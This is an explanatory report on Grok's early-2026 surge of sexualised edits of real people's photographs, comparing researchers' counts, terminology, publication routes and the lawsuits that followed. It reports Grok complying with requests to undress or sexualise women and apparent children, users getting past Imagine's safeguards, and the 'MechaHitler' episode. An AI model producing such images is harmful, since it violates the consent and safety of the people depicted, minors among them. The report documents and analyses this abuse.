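# Grok's Sexualised Images and Sam Altman's January 2026 Remark About Grok

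## What Altman said about Grok, and the image tool he was taken to mean

On 20 January 2026, Elon Musk and Sam Altman argued publicly on the social network X (formerly Twitter) over whose products do more harm. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Musk founded and ran xAI, which makes the rival chatbot Grok and at that time also owned X. Towards the end of a long post, Altman wrote, "I won't even start on some of the Grok decisions." For about three weeks, people on X had been using Grok to turn photographs of real people, most of them women and some of them children, into sexualised pictures. Several news outlets took Altman to mean those pictures, though he did not mention them.

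The argument had started a day earlier. On 19 January, according to NDTV (2026), Musk shared a report of a murder-suicide involving a man who had held delusional conversations with ChatGPT, and called the case "diabolical". The next day he shared a claim by DogeDesigner, an influencer account that mostly covers cryptocurrency, that ChatGPT was linked to nine deaths, and added, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." DogeDesigner gave no source for the figure, and Forbes could not verify it (*Musk And Altman Clash Over AI Safety*).

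Altman replied some hours later. Complex's *ChatGPT Murder-Suicide* has the fullest text of his reply. He complained that Musk attacked ChatGPT for being too restrictive on some days and too relaxed on others. He wrote that almost a billion people use it, some of them perhaps in "very fragile mental states", and that the deaths were tragic and complicated cases that deserved respect. He then attributed more than 50 deaths to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by Musk's car company, Tesla. He said his first thought when he rode in a car using it was that it was "far from a safe thing for Tesla to have released". The sentence about Grok comes next, and the post ends with "You take 'every accusation is a confession' so far."

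Altman wrote nothing else about Grok. He did not name any image, product feature or regulator, and he did not say which decisions he meant or who had made them.

Altman also had an interest in criticising Grok. He and Musk were among the founders of OpenAI in 2015. Musk left its board in 2018, set up xAI in 2023 and by January 2026 was seeking up to $134 billion in a lawsuit claiming that OpenAI had defrauded him by abandoning its non-profit form. The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had described the suit as part of a strategy of harassment a week before the exchange, and that jury selection was due in late April. Altman's jibe is therefore poor evidence about Grok, and he offered no facts to support it.

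### How news outlets read the sentence

Some outlets printed the Grok sentence without comment, including The Independent and Business Insider, in *The gloves are off*. TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard* (2026) called it an "especially pointed aside" but did not elaborate. Other outlets mentioned the images near the quotation. Complex followed it with news that California's attorney general had ordered xAI to stop the creation of non-consensual sexualised imagery. A little further down its story, NDTV recalled the backlash over Grok pictures of real people, including minors, in bikinis. A reader of either story would probably connect the remark to the images, but neither outlet stated the connection.

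Forbes went further, describing Altman as "blasting Grok" and explaining that Grok had been under fire for generating non-consensual sexual imagery. Asianet Newsable, an Indian site carrying copy from Stocktwits, a social network for investors, made the link explicit. It said Altman's sentence was "referring to" the surge of explicit images made with Grok on X, and added that the surge had prompted regulatory probes in Europe, India and Malaysia. Neither Forbes nor Asianet Newsable quoted Altman, or anyone at OpenAI, in support. Firstpost's *Don’t let your loved ones use ChatGPT* wrongly reported that Altman himself mentioned the sexual imagery when he hit back. Singh (2026), writing for the Indian channel NewsX, stayed closer to Altman's words, saying he criticised "controversial moves" that xAI had made with Grok.

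So the link to the images is journalists' interpretation, but the timing supports it. Four days before Altman's post, PBS interviewed a specialist about what the Grok images meant for the safety of women and minors. The day before that interview, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, had sued over pictures of herself. On the day of the post, three Asian governments were blocking access to Grok. xAI had also just made decisions about Grok, limiting image replies on X to paying subscribers on 9 January and announcing wider restrictions on 14 January. Readers who followed technology news that week would have thought of the images first when they saw the words "Grok decisions".

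The context of the remark also supports this reading, though less strongly. Altman had just said in his post that Tesla released something unsafe, so a complaint about Grok decisions reads naturally as a second example of a company releasing a product it should have held back.

But critics of Grok had plenty of other material, and Altman had used some of it. In May 2025, the chatbot spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one about a baseball player's statistics. Altman joined in the mockery, saying he was "sure xAI will provide a full and transparent explanation soon" and then imitating the malfunctioning bot (Fortune, 2025). xAI said that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to the instructions that guide Grok's replies on X. If that is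 true, the word "decisions" fits the episode poorly, because the company had not decided on the change. Altman may not have believed xAI's explanation.

A better rival candidate is the set of animated companions that xAI added to Grok in July 2025, one of them a sexualised anime character. PC Gamer's *You will definitely see some companies go make Japanese anime sex bots* takes its title from a remark Altman made to reporters the next month, when he also said that OpenAI would not make them. He did not name the companies then either, but Telecomlive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes fun of Elon Musk’s Grok* (2025) presented Grok as the target. It also reports him saying that OpenAI did not want to exploit people in "fragile mental states", almost the same phrase he used of ChatGPT's users in January 2026. The companions were a deliberate product choice, they raised the question of vulnerable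 users that Altman and Musk were arguing about, and Altman had already spoken of such products with distaste.

A particularly clear example of a decision about Grok came in July 2025, when xAI instructed it to be "politically incorrect". The bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction, then put it back within about a week.

Altman wrote "some of the Grok decisions", in the plural and without a date, so he may well have had several of these in mind. The images were very probably among them and may have been the main one. Nothing in the post concerns the regulators. The reporters who covered it added them to the story.

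A reply from Musk might have settled the question, but Complex reported that week that he "did not appear to respond", and representatives of the two men did not immediately answer Business Insider's request for comment. Musk did compare the two chatbots in a legal deposition that became news in late February. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026), he linked ChatGPT to suicides and claimed that Grok had a safer record. The January quarrel had the same theme, but his comparison did not answer Altman's remark. By July the two men were arguing about other things. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk revived the nickname "Scam Altman" after Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets, and that Altman retorted that Musk was selling investors on data centres in space.

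### Grok, X and the company behind them

Grok is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce written answers. It also has image and video tools. xAI released it to a small group of users in November 2023, and at first only paying subscribers to X could use it. From December 2024 anyone on X could use it, within limits. Musk promoted it as less "woke" than its competitors and less likely to refuse "spicy" questions.

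SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since absorbed xAI and renamed it, first as SpaceXAI and then as SpaceX Super Intelligence. This report uses the name xAI, as nearly all the documents from early 2026 do.

Unlike most chatbots, Grok can be used in public. Conversations with ChatGPT are normally private. Grok offers private conversations too, but it also has an account on X, and any user can bring it into a public discussion by typing its name. Grok then replies in a post that everyone can read. Most of this traffic is harmless. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an analysis of 41,000 public exchanges in which people mostly asked Grok for information, had it check facts or drew it into debates. The paper itself studies requests to alter photographs of real people.

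### What the terms cover

The reports on Altman's post describe the same pictures differently. NDTV writes of people "in bikinis", Forbes of "sexual deepfakes" (a deepfake is an AI-made picture, video or recording that passes for a real person), and Asianet Newsable of "explicit images". These descriptions differ in seriousness, and in some countries the difference determines whether anyone has broken the law.

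*Sexualised image* is the broadest of the usual terms. It means a picture that shows a person in revealing clothing, undressed or in a sexual pose, whether or not the person consented or even exists. A picture of an invented adult in lingerie counts, as does one that a woman makes of herself. Researchers draw the boundary in different places, which is one reason their totals differ.

A *non-consensual intimate image* is a nude or sexual picture of a real person, made or shared without their consent. The term predates AI and includes ordinary photographs, such as those a former partner posts out of spite. Fontana and colleagues use a narrower label, non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery, for AI-generated sexualised depictions of a real person made or shared without consent. They treat it as one form of image-based sexual abuse, legal scholars' term for creating or distributing nude or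 sexual images without consent. The harm can be grave even when the picture is fake or no law covers it. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of 75 interviews in which victims of such abuse described isolation, a rupture in their social lives and a sense that their existence was under threat.

*Nudification* means using AI to alter a photograph so that a clothed person appears undressed or nearly so. People often use the word loosely for everything Grok users did to photographs, including much that was not nudification. Fontana and colleagues sorted the requests in the abusive conversations they identified in February and March 2026, and one conversation could fall into several categories. About 60% asked for a more revealing picture, 54% for a sexualised outfit, and 42% for Grok to remove clothing or increase nudity. Counting only requests to undress someone would have missed more than half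 of those conversations.

*CSAM* stands for child sexual abuse material. Consent is irrelevant here, because a child cannot give it. In many countries the term covers AI-generated pictures as well as photographs of real abuse, but not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition. A picture of a girl in a bikini that Grok made from a photograph of her in school clothes is a sexualised image of a minor, but whether it counts as CSAM depends on the country, the pose and what the picture shows.

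Suppose a stranger takes a photograph of a woman in a winter coat and has Grok put her in a swimsuit. The result is a sexualised image and, by Fontana and colleagues' definition, also synthetic intimate imagery. Whether it is an intimate image in law is less certain. Canadian legislators debated this boundary in April 2026. They extended a criminal bill to "nearly nude" AI-generated pictures but voted down a wider proposal covering sexualised or humiliating contexts. The legal case would usually be simpler if the stranger had asked for the woman to appear naked.

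Consent is also hard for researchers to judge, because a picture does not show whether its subject agreed to it. An edit of a user's own selfie can look much the same as an edit of a stranger's. Fontana and colleagues therefore examined whole conversations: the earlier post that gives the context, the user's request and Grok's answer.

### Three ways to edit a photograph

In January 2026 a person who wanted Grok to alter a photograph could go about it in three ways.

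The most visible way to have Grok edit a photograph was to ask its account in a public thread. The user replied to a post containing a photograph, or attached one, then tagged the account and described the change. Grok replied with the edited picture.

X also had an "Edit image" button, which let users edit pictures with Grok on the network without publicly asking its account. On 9 January, xAI stopped the account from posting pictures for people who did not pay, but the button still worked for everybody.

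The third way was standalone Grok, the separate app and website. Users could upload a photograph, describe what they wanted and get back an altered version. Its image and video tool, Imagine, could also make short clips and had a "Spicy" mode that permitted nudity and sexual content. What users made there appeared on X only if somebody posted it.

This division shapes much of the evidence about Grok. Researchers can read the account's replies as any visitor to X can, and Fontana and colleagues collected their conversations there. Nobody outside the company can observe the private routes this way, so figures for the public account leave out whatever people made with standalone Grok and kept to themselves or shared elsewhere. A restriction on one route can also leave the others open, so when someone says xAI has "restricted Grok", readers need to know which route was restricted.

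### From four steps to one

Tools for making fake sexual pictures of real people existed long before Grok. In the late 2010s, making such pictures took some skill in machine learning. Public apps then automated most of the work, and by 2023 some were on sale in Apple's and Google's app stores. Forums grew around these tools, where people who could not make the pictures themselves asked, and sometimes paid, others to make them.

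Fontana and colleagues break the older process into four steps:

1. Get hold of a tool that can do the job, usually a dedicated undressing app or website, or an image model that someone has specially adapted.
2. Find a photograph of the target and upload it.
3. Generate the fake in private.
4. Publish it somewhere else, as a separate act.

The maker has to find the tool, may need some skill to use it, and then needs somewhere to post the picture. Fontana and colleagues attach particular importance to the gap between making the picture and publishing it. During that time the maker may lose interest or reconsider, and a platform that checks uploads has a chance to block the picture.

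The public route to Grok on X removed most of these obstacles. Grok was built into a network that people already had open for other reasons, and using it took only a written reply. The photograph was usually on X too, often because the target had posted it. Grok's answer was a public post, so it generated and published the new picture in one step. The picture appeared in the thread where the user had asked for it. When the request was a reply to the target's own post, the picture appeared directly beneath her photograph, where her readers could see it. Fontana and colleagues describe production, distribution and targeting as having become a single act.

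"One step" is a slight exaggeration. The user still had to choose a victim and, if the photograph was not already on X, find and attach it. Undressing apps had made such images easy to generate years earlier, and Grok made this easier mainly by being free, familiar and close at hand. The main change was that Grok also published the images. Makers of undressing apps do not normally post their customers' pictures on a large social network under their own name. The Grok account did, and the company that ran the account also owned the network.

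However, the argument applies only to the public thread. A person who uploaded a photograph to standalone Grok, generated a picture and sent it to a group chat was following the old sequence almost exactly, but with a famous brand instead of an obscure one. The content may have been worse, because Imagine allowed nudity, but it lacked the instant audience.

Pictures posted on X were also hard to get removed. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit, done before the surge, in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual pictures to X. When they reported the pictures as non-consensual, X removed none within three weeks, but it quickly removed similar pictures reported as copyright violations. A woman who found a fake of herself under her own post had little reason to expect the ordinary complaint form to help.

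### From August 2024 to the surge

Grok could not make pictures until August 2024, when xAI added Flux, an image generator from another company, Black Forest Labs. A journalist at The Verge, a technology site, tried requests that other services would have blocked and got pictures of politicians, celebrities, terrorism and drug use. Grok refused only one request, for a naked woman. In December 2024 xAI replaced Flux with its own model, Aurora, and reviewers again noted that it had few restrictions but would not produce nudes. Nudity was therefore roughly xAI's limit at this stage, and much of what users later requested stopped short of it.

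In March 2025, xAI began letting Grok's users upload a photograph and have Grok edit it. By May, people were reportedly using Grok to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie. At the end of July, xAI released Imagine, which had a Spicy mode and safeguards meant to prevent fake nudes of real people, but users got past the safeguards immediately.

Fontana and colleagues date the rollout of Grok's image editing to December 2025, which seems to conflict with the March launch. The March feature probably worked on photographs that users uploaded to Grok, and the December one extended editing to pictures already on X. In either case, the first reports of people using Grok to undress others in images came about seven months before the December feature, so the misuse was not a surprise.

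The scale increased in December. By the end of the month, large numbers of X users were publicly asking the Grok account to undress women in photographs, without the women's permission. Some also asked it to add sexual poses, or blood and bruises. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, later estimated that Grok had produced millions of sexualised images in the weeks after the rollout. News organisations began covering the story in the first days of January 2026.

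## Counts of the images Grok posted in public

The figures for how many sexualised images Grok posted come from people outside the company. In late 2025 Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology asked X for data on Grok under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that lets researchers request public data from very large platforms. X declined. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research on sexual images by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group. Journalists, campaigners and academics therefore collected and counted the posts they could see from the Grok account. Their estimates of the share of Grok's images that were sexualised range from 3% to 85%, largely because they counted different things.

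### The first days

Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting plagiarism and AI-made content, made one of the earliest estimates. In December its analysts estimated that Grok was producing roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*.

AI Forensics, a non-profit based in Paris, followed with a much larger analysis, described in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). On 2 January Bouchaud collected, without filtering for content, about 20,000 images that the Grok account had posted from 25 December to 1 January. About 8,500 users had asked for them. Bouchaud then used one of Google's Gemini models to label whether each image showed a person, how old that person looked, whether they looked male or female, and whether they wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. By this measure, 53%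 of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and 81% of those people looked like women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions.

"Minimal attire" describes only the finished picture, so the count includes women whom a stranger had undressed as well as women who were already on a beach in the original photograph. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok over the same eight days. At least a quarter requested an image. About 95% of the 50,000 were replies, and in 97.5% of those the user was replying to somebody else. That figure covers every kind of reply that mentioned Grok, including questions of fact, so it does not show how often users were editing their own pictures. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief that came out two weeks later, wrongly describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images.

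Reuters counted requests rather than images. Its reporters reviewed what people publicly asked Grok to do during ten minutes around midday, US Eastern time, on 2 January. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reports 102 attempts to edit photographs so that the people in them wore bikinis. Most of the targets were young women, but users also targeted a few men, some politicians and a monkey. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly complied in seven more.

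That makes a compliance rate of about 21%, or 27% with the partial cases. Such a rate can't be calculated from a count of finished images alone. The figure is probably too low, because most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes and in at least one case Reuters could not establish whether Grok had complied. Ten minutes is also a very short observation period.

*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, covers a larger set of requests. CIR staff collected these 1,625 requests on 7 January. About 72% concerned images of women, and nearly all of those were sexualised. CIR selected only abusive requests, so the collection shows whom people targeted but not how common the abuse was.

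Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, calculated the highest share, with 85% of Grok's images overall being sexualised. She analysed what the Grok account posted over 24 hours, from 5 to 6 January, and found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or nudifying. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story, compares this with an average of 79 new images an hour on the other five leading websites for such material. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because Oh's figure for Grok includes suggestive images and the figure for the other sites covers AI undressing.

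Oh's rate works out at about 112 images a minute. WIRED reporters watching the same feed on 6 January found at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or various stages of undress in just under five minutes, or about 18 a minute. None contained nudity. Reporters counting by hand catch only part of a fast feed, so WIRED's figure is best read as a minimum.

### From a sample to a total

Two much larger estimates appeared on 22 January. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X. The Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, to 8 January. It had posted 311,762 in the previous nine days.

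The reporters ran 525,000 of the images, all from 1 to 7 January, through two AI models. One picked out images containing women and the other sexual images. The reporters then checked a selection by eye. They concluded that at least 41% were probably sexualised images of women, which would mean 1.8 million if the same share held for all 4.4 million. They call this a conservative estimate.

Their total casts some doubt on Oh's count. If Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, it averaged about 20,000 an hour. If Oh's 6,700 an hour made up 85% of Grok's output, the whole output on 5 and 6 January was only about 7,900 an hour. Either Oh picked a slow day in the middle of the surge, or she captured only part of what Grok posted, in which case her hourly figure is too low.

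The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a smaller sample than the Times and a broader definition. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X; a court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending in January. The group's researchers drew 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that the Grok account posted in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. They counted a photorealistic image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Images depicting sexual fluids also counted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the researchers used an AI tool to sort the images.

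The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the group's table, which makes it possible to follow the calculation:

- The researchers classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualised, or 64.975%. Applied to about 4.62 million images, that gives 3,002,712.
- They classed 101 of the 20,000 as sexualised images of likely children, or 0.505%. Applied to the same total, that gives 23,338.

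Each image in the sample therefore stands for about 231 on X. The totals are not precise to the last few digits, but with a random sample of this size, chance alone would rarely shift the three million by more than about 30,000 in either direction. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images. Chance alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and if the researchers wrongly counted 20 of the 101, the total drops by about 4,600. News stories also gave rates of 190 sexualised images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds. These rates are the two totals averaged over 11 days, although Grok's output rose steeply during that time.

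These margins do not account for mistakes by the AI tool, and they hold only if a swimsuit is enough to make a picture sexualised. The bikini picture that Musk shared would count under that definition. The researchers also did not look at the requests behind the images, so their total of three million includes edited photographs of real women, pictures of invented people and pictures that users made of themselves.

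The Times counted only women, which explains part of the gap between its 41% and the Center's 65%. If women made up 81% of the people in the Center's sexualised images, as they did among the lightly dressed people in Bouchaud's sample, sexualised images of women would be about 53% of the images Grok posted, still well above 41%. The Times presumably also used a stricter test of what counts as sexual.

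Other accounts of the Center's estimate often left out these qualifications. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, describes all three million as non-consensual. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) implies much the same by calling them deepfakes in its headline. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) calls them images of women and children, although the Center counted men too. Given what people were publicly asking Grok to do, a very large number of the images must have been edits made without their subjects' consent, but the Center did not measure how many.

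### Pictures of apparent children

The Center's figure of 23,000 counts images in the category its table labels "Likely Children", which covers images that appear to show a child and meet the group's general definition of sexualised. An image of a child in a swimsuit qualifies. In one example that Engadget describes, somebody had Grok turn a girl's before-school selfie into a picture of her in a bikini. Not every such picture is legally CSAM, so the figure is not a count of CSAM. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* nevertheless reported that the Center had found Grok creating "child sexual abuse material every 41 seconds".

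Organisations that apply legal definitions were more cautious in early January. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, told WIRED that some of the images of young people it had received did not meet the Australian definition of child sexual exploitation material. By 8 January, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British body that classifies suspected CSAM and reports it to the police, had found nothing from Grok on X that it considered clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026).

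These findings do not show that the Center's 23,000 images were lawful. Neither body appears to have examined the Center's sample, and the IWF gave its view just over a week after the surge began. Some of the public pictures were also much worse than a child in a swimsuit. In one post Bouchaud describes, other users replied to a young person's photograph with a series of degrading requests, ending with one for an explicitly sexual scene, and Grok complied with all of them.

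About 2% of Bouchaud's 20,000 images, or some 400, showed people who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the children in the sample looked younger than five. The 30 images make up 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the Center's rate. The Center's definition included sexual poses as well as clothing, and its sample covered more of the surge, so the two results need not conflict.

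In both cases the researchers had to judge age by appearance. Gemini put the median apparent age of the women in Bouchaud's sample at 22.5, and 92% of them looked under 30. With so many people apparently only a few years over 18, a small but consistent error by Gemini would put many of them in the wrong age group. Bouchaud's category, "18 years old or younger", includes adults of 18, but AI Forensics' later brief describes the same people as under 18. Gemini also estimated ages from Grok's version of each picture, which may have altered the face or body.

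Tracing a photograph to its origin would often show how old the person in it is, since whoever posted it may have given an age or be easy to identify. Reuters tried this for the women in its ten-minute count but could not immediately establish the identities or ages of most of them, and nobody can do it for millions of images.

### The Delft study

Most of the January counts did not account for consent. Fontana and colleagues made it central to their study of the Grok account in February and March, looking for conversations in which a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok supplied it.

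X had refused to give the researchers data, so they set up ten accounts to collect it. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, these accounts checked the Grok account's replies page at random times each day and saved the latest conversations, usually about 20 at a time. The researchers acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. They collected 2,039,067 conversations, which they regard as an approximately random sample of Grok's public activity. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them. The researchers could no longer retrieve the pictures from 1,436 of those, which left 50,041 conversations to analyse.

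The team ran all 50,041 conversations through Qwen3.5, an openly available AI model that handles both text and pictures. They used it to check whether the user had asked for intimate imagery of a real person and, by comparing the pictures before and after, whether Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both criteria. One person then reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed.

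The reviewer rejected 42% of what the model had flagged. Without that review, the result would have been 5.3%. The January estimates could also be wrong, since they relied on AI models with only partial checks by people. But their error may be much smaller, because a model can recognise a bikini more easily than an abusive request.

The study may also have missed cases, because nobody reviewed the other 47,398 conversations. Fontana and colleagues think it missed few. Three of them independently labelled 200 test conversations, and judged by their majority labels, the model found more than 98% of the real requests and of the cases where Grok complied. But the model had flagged half of the test conversations, whereas in the full collection unflagged conversations outnumber flagged ones by about 18 to 1, so rare mistakes matter more than the test suggests. If the model missed one case in every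 100 unflagged conversations, it missed about 470 in total, and the true rate is nearer 4% than 3%.

To judge consent, one annotator looked at how users referred to the person in the picture. In 57 of the 1,526 conversations, users wrote as though they were that person. Excluding those leaves 1,469 conversations, or 2.94%. The researchers treat this only as a rough guide, since a user could pose as the woman in a photograph or have a friend's permission. Even so, the great majority of these users were asking for sexualised pictures of other people.

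Only 5.2% of the confirmed conversations involved a change into swimwear, although bikinis had dominated the reports in January. The largest categories were more revealing pictures, sexualised outfits and removal of clothing. Another 28% of conversations involved a particular costume, and 20% a different pose or camera angle. In others, users asked Grok to make clothing sheer, exaggerate parts of the body or add props and effects. The shift away from swimwear fits what Conger and colleagues noticed in late January, when Grok was already ignoring most requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Three quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. Many of these requests sound harmless without the photograph, so a filter that checks only for sexual words would miss them.

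In 86% of the conversations, the user targeted one person. About 81% of the targets were feminine-presenting, the study's term for people who looked like women or girls in the pictures, and the rest were masculine-presenting. In a sample the researchers checked, the model's labels for gender presentation were almost always right. Musk was among the most frequently identified targets.

The study's figures on what kind of people were targeted are much weaker. The model classed 25.1% of the targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals, with smaller shares for politicians, adult content creators and others. When the researchers checked 200 of these labels, only 52% were correct. The human annotators often disagreed too, because a photograph and a short profile on X may not reveal whether a woman has a public career. Fontana and colleagues call the 22.7% conservative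 because some people in the other categories may really be private individuals. But the model could equally have labelled some content creators as private individuals, so the true share may be higher or lower. It is safe to say that some of the targets were not famous, but the percentage is too unreliable to quote as a measurement.

A few users were responsible for much of the abuse found in the study. The confirmed requests came from 839 people, about 4% of everyone in the sample who had asked for an image. Of those, 170 appeared more than once and accounted for 56% of the cases. The nine most active accounted for 20%, or about 34 cases each. The other 669 appeared only once, though some may have made further requests that the sample missed. Suspending the most persistent users would have removed a good part of the material, but hundreds of others would still have been using Grok this way.

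### Comparing January with the spring

The Center's 65% and the Delft study's 3% measure different things, so the difference between them does not show that the problem had almost disappeared by March.

| Count | Dates in 2025–26 | Sample | What qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images | A person in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in The Decoder | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 images | A person in revealing clothing or a sexual situation, or sexual fluids | 65% |
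| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | A sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% |
| Reuters | 2 January | 102 requests | A bikini edit that Grok fully carried out | At least 21% |
| Oh, in The Star | 5–6 January | 24 hours of images | A sexually suggestive or nudifying image | 6,700 an hour |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations | An explicit request for intimate imagery of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | 3.05% |

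The definitions probably matter most. Suppose one user asks Grok to invent a woman in lingerie, and another posts a picture of herself at a swimming pool and asks for a nicer sky. The Center would count both results as sexualised if they looked like photographs, while Fontana and colleagues would count neither. The Delft definition would have given a figure below 65%, perhaps far below, for the images of early January, but nobody has applied it to them. Nobody has applied the Center's definition to the images of February and March either.

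The denominators differ too, because the Center calculated a share of images and Fontana and colleagues calculated a share of conversations in which Grok made an image. The people asking had also changed, because from 9 January only paying subscribers could have the Grok account edit pictures. AI Forensics found that X's verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, made 22% of the images before that date and virtually all of them afterwards. The whole Delft collection dates from after xAI's further restrictions of 14 January. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable earlier data, and they state that they cannot tell whether the abuse rose, fell or stayed the same.

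It seems very likely that the Grok account was posting far fewer sexualised images by mid-January than in the first week of the year. AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January and found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of the account's images, down from 53% at the turn of the year. Conger and colleagues report that the total number of images also dropped sharply once X limited the feature to subscribers. By February and March, Grok was producing an image in only about 2.5% of its public conversations. In the last week of December, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok had asked for an image, although that figure counts requests rather than images produced.

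Confirmed cases of abuse still appeared throughout the Delft collection, usually in a few per cent of each day's image conversations and once in slightly more than 6%. The 1,526 cases average about 41 a day. This is a minimum for the public account, because the sample covered only part of Grok's traffic, and the size of that part is unknown.

### Deleted posts and standalone Grok

None of these counts includes posts that disappeared before anyone collected them. An analyst who tracks deepfakes gathered links to more than 15,000 Grok images during two hours on 31 December. When WIRED checked over a third of the links about a week later, more than 2,500 no longer worked, so nearly half of the images it checked may have disappeared. Users may have deleted some and X may have removed others. If the worst images disappeared first, a sample collected late will look milder than what people saw at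 the time.

As of 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children that the Center's researchers had identified in their sample were still up on X. The researchers also found that anyone with a picture's direct address could still open some pictures after the posts containing them were removed.

The counts also don't measure how many people the images harmed. One woman may appear in hundreds of pictures, and one picture may reach a few people or a million.

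Outsiders cannot sample the output of standalone Grok or of X's "Edit image" button, and this is the largest gap in the counts. The best evidence about the standalone app and website comes from links that users had shared. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* describes about 1,200 links to pictures and videos made with Imagine, which somebody had archived since August 2025. Bouchaud reviewed the links and found that about 800 still led to content. Much of it was far more explicit than anything the Grok account posted, including full nudity, sexual violence and videos of real female celebrities in sex acts. AI Forensics judged that almost a tenth of the 800 items showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity.

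That proportion cannot be generalised to everything people made with standalone Grok. Users chose which links to share, and someone else chose which to archive, so shocking material may be heavily over-represented. The same caution applies to about 2,000 Grok conversations that AI Forensics examined later in January. The overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, and the group reported images of suspected minors to French regulators. These collections prove that people used Grok to make this material, but not how often.

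The clearest reports of illegal images also concern standalone Grok. Users of a dark web forum boasted that they had made sexualised and topless pictures of girls with Imagine. The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that IWF analysts found the pictures, judged the girls to be between 11 and 13, and said the images would be CSAM under British law. The link to Grok rests partly on the users' claims, though the head of the IWF's hotline said the images appeared to come from the tool. A sample of the Grok account's posts would not include these images.

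## Reports from people depicted, and their lawsuits

The counts cover pictures that researchers could collect from X. Lawsuits describe how particular people learned of the pictures, whom they complained to and what happened as a result. They also describe pictures that never appeared on X, some of which were discovered only because police were investigating the men who made them. Nearly all of this is still allegation. The reported rulings deal with procedure, such as where a case should be heard and whether the plaintiffs may stay anonymous, and none decides whether xAI is liable.

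### People who found pictures of themselves on X

In early January, Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political strategist, spoke publicly about Grok's pictures of her, and on 15 January she sued xAI in a New York state court. She alleges that Grok altered a photograph of her at 14, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini, according to an AP story in Newsday. Other pictures showed her as an adult in sexualised positions. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she also alleges that Grok made nude pictures of her and that xAI failed to act on her public and private requests to remove them.

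St. Clair's suit alleges that Grok was defective in design, manufacture and marketing, and also claims negligence and unjust enrichment (MLex, *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026)). xAI had the case moved to federal court and countersued in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue there. The federal judge in New York refused her an emergency order against xAI but told the company to explain why he should not grant one later (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026)). He also asked why the case should not go to Texas. By July the court had decided to send it there, and St. Clair had asked a federal appeals court to step in. The judge refused to delay the transfer in the meantime because she had not shown that her appeal was likely to succeed (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay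 Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026)). His ruling did not address whether her allegations are true.

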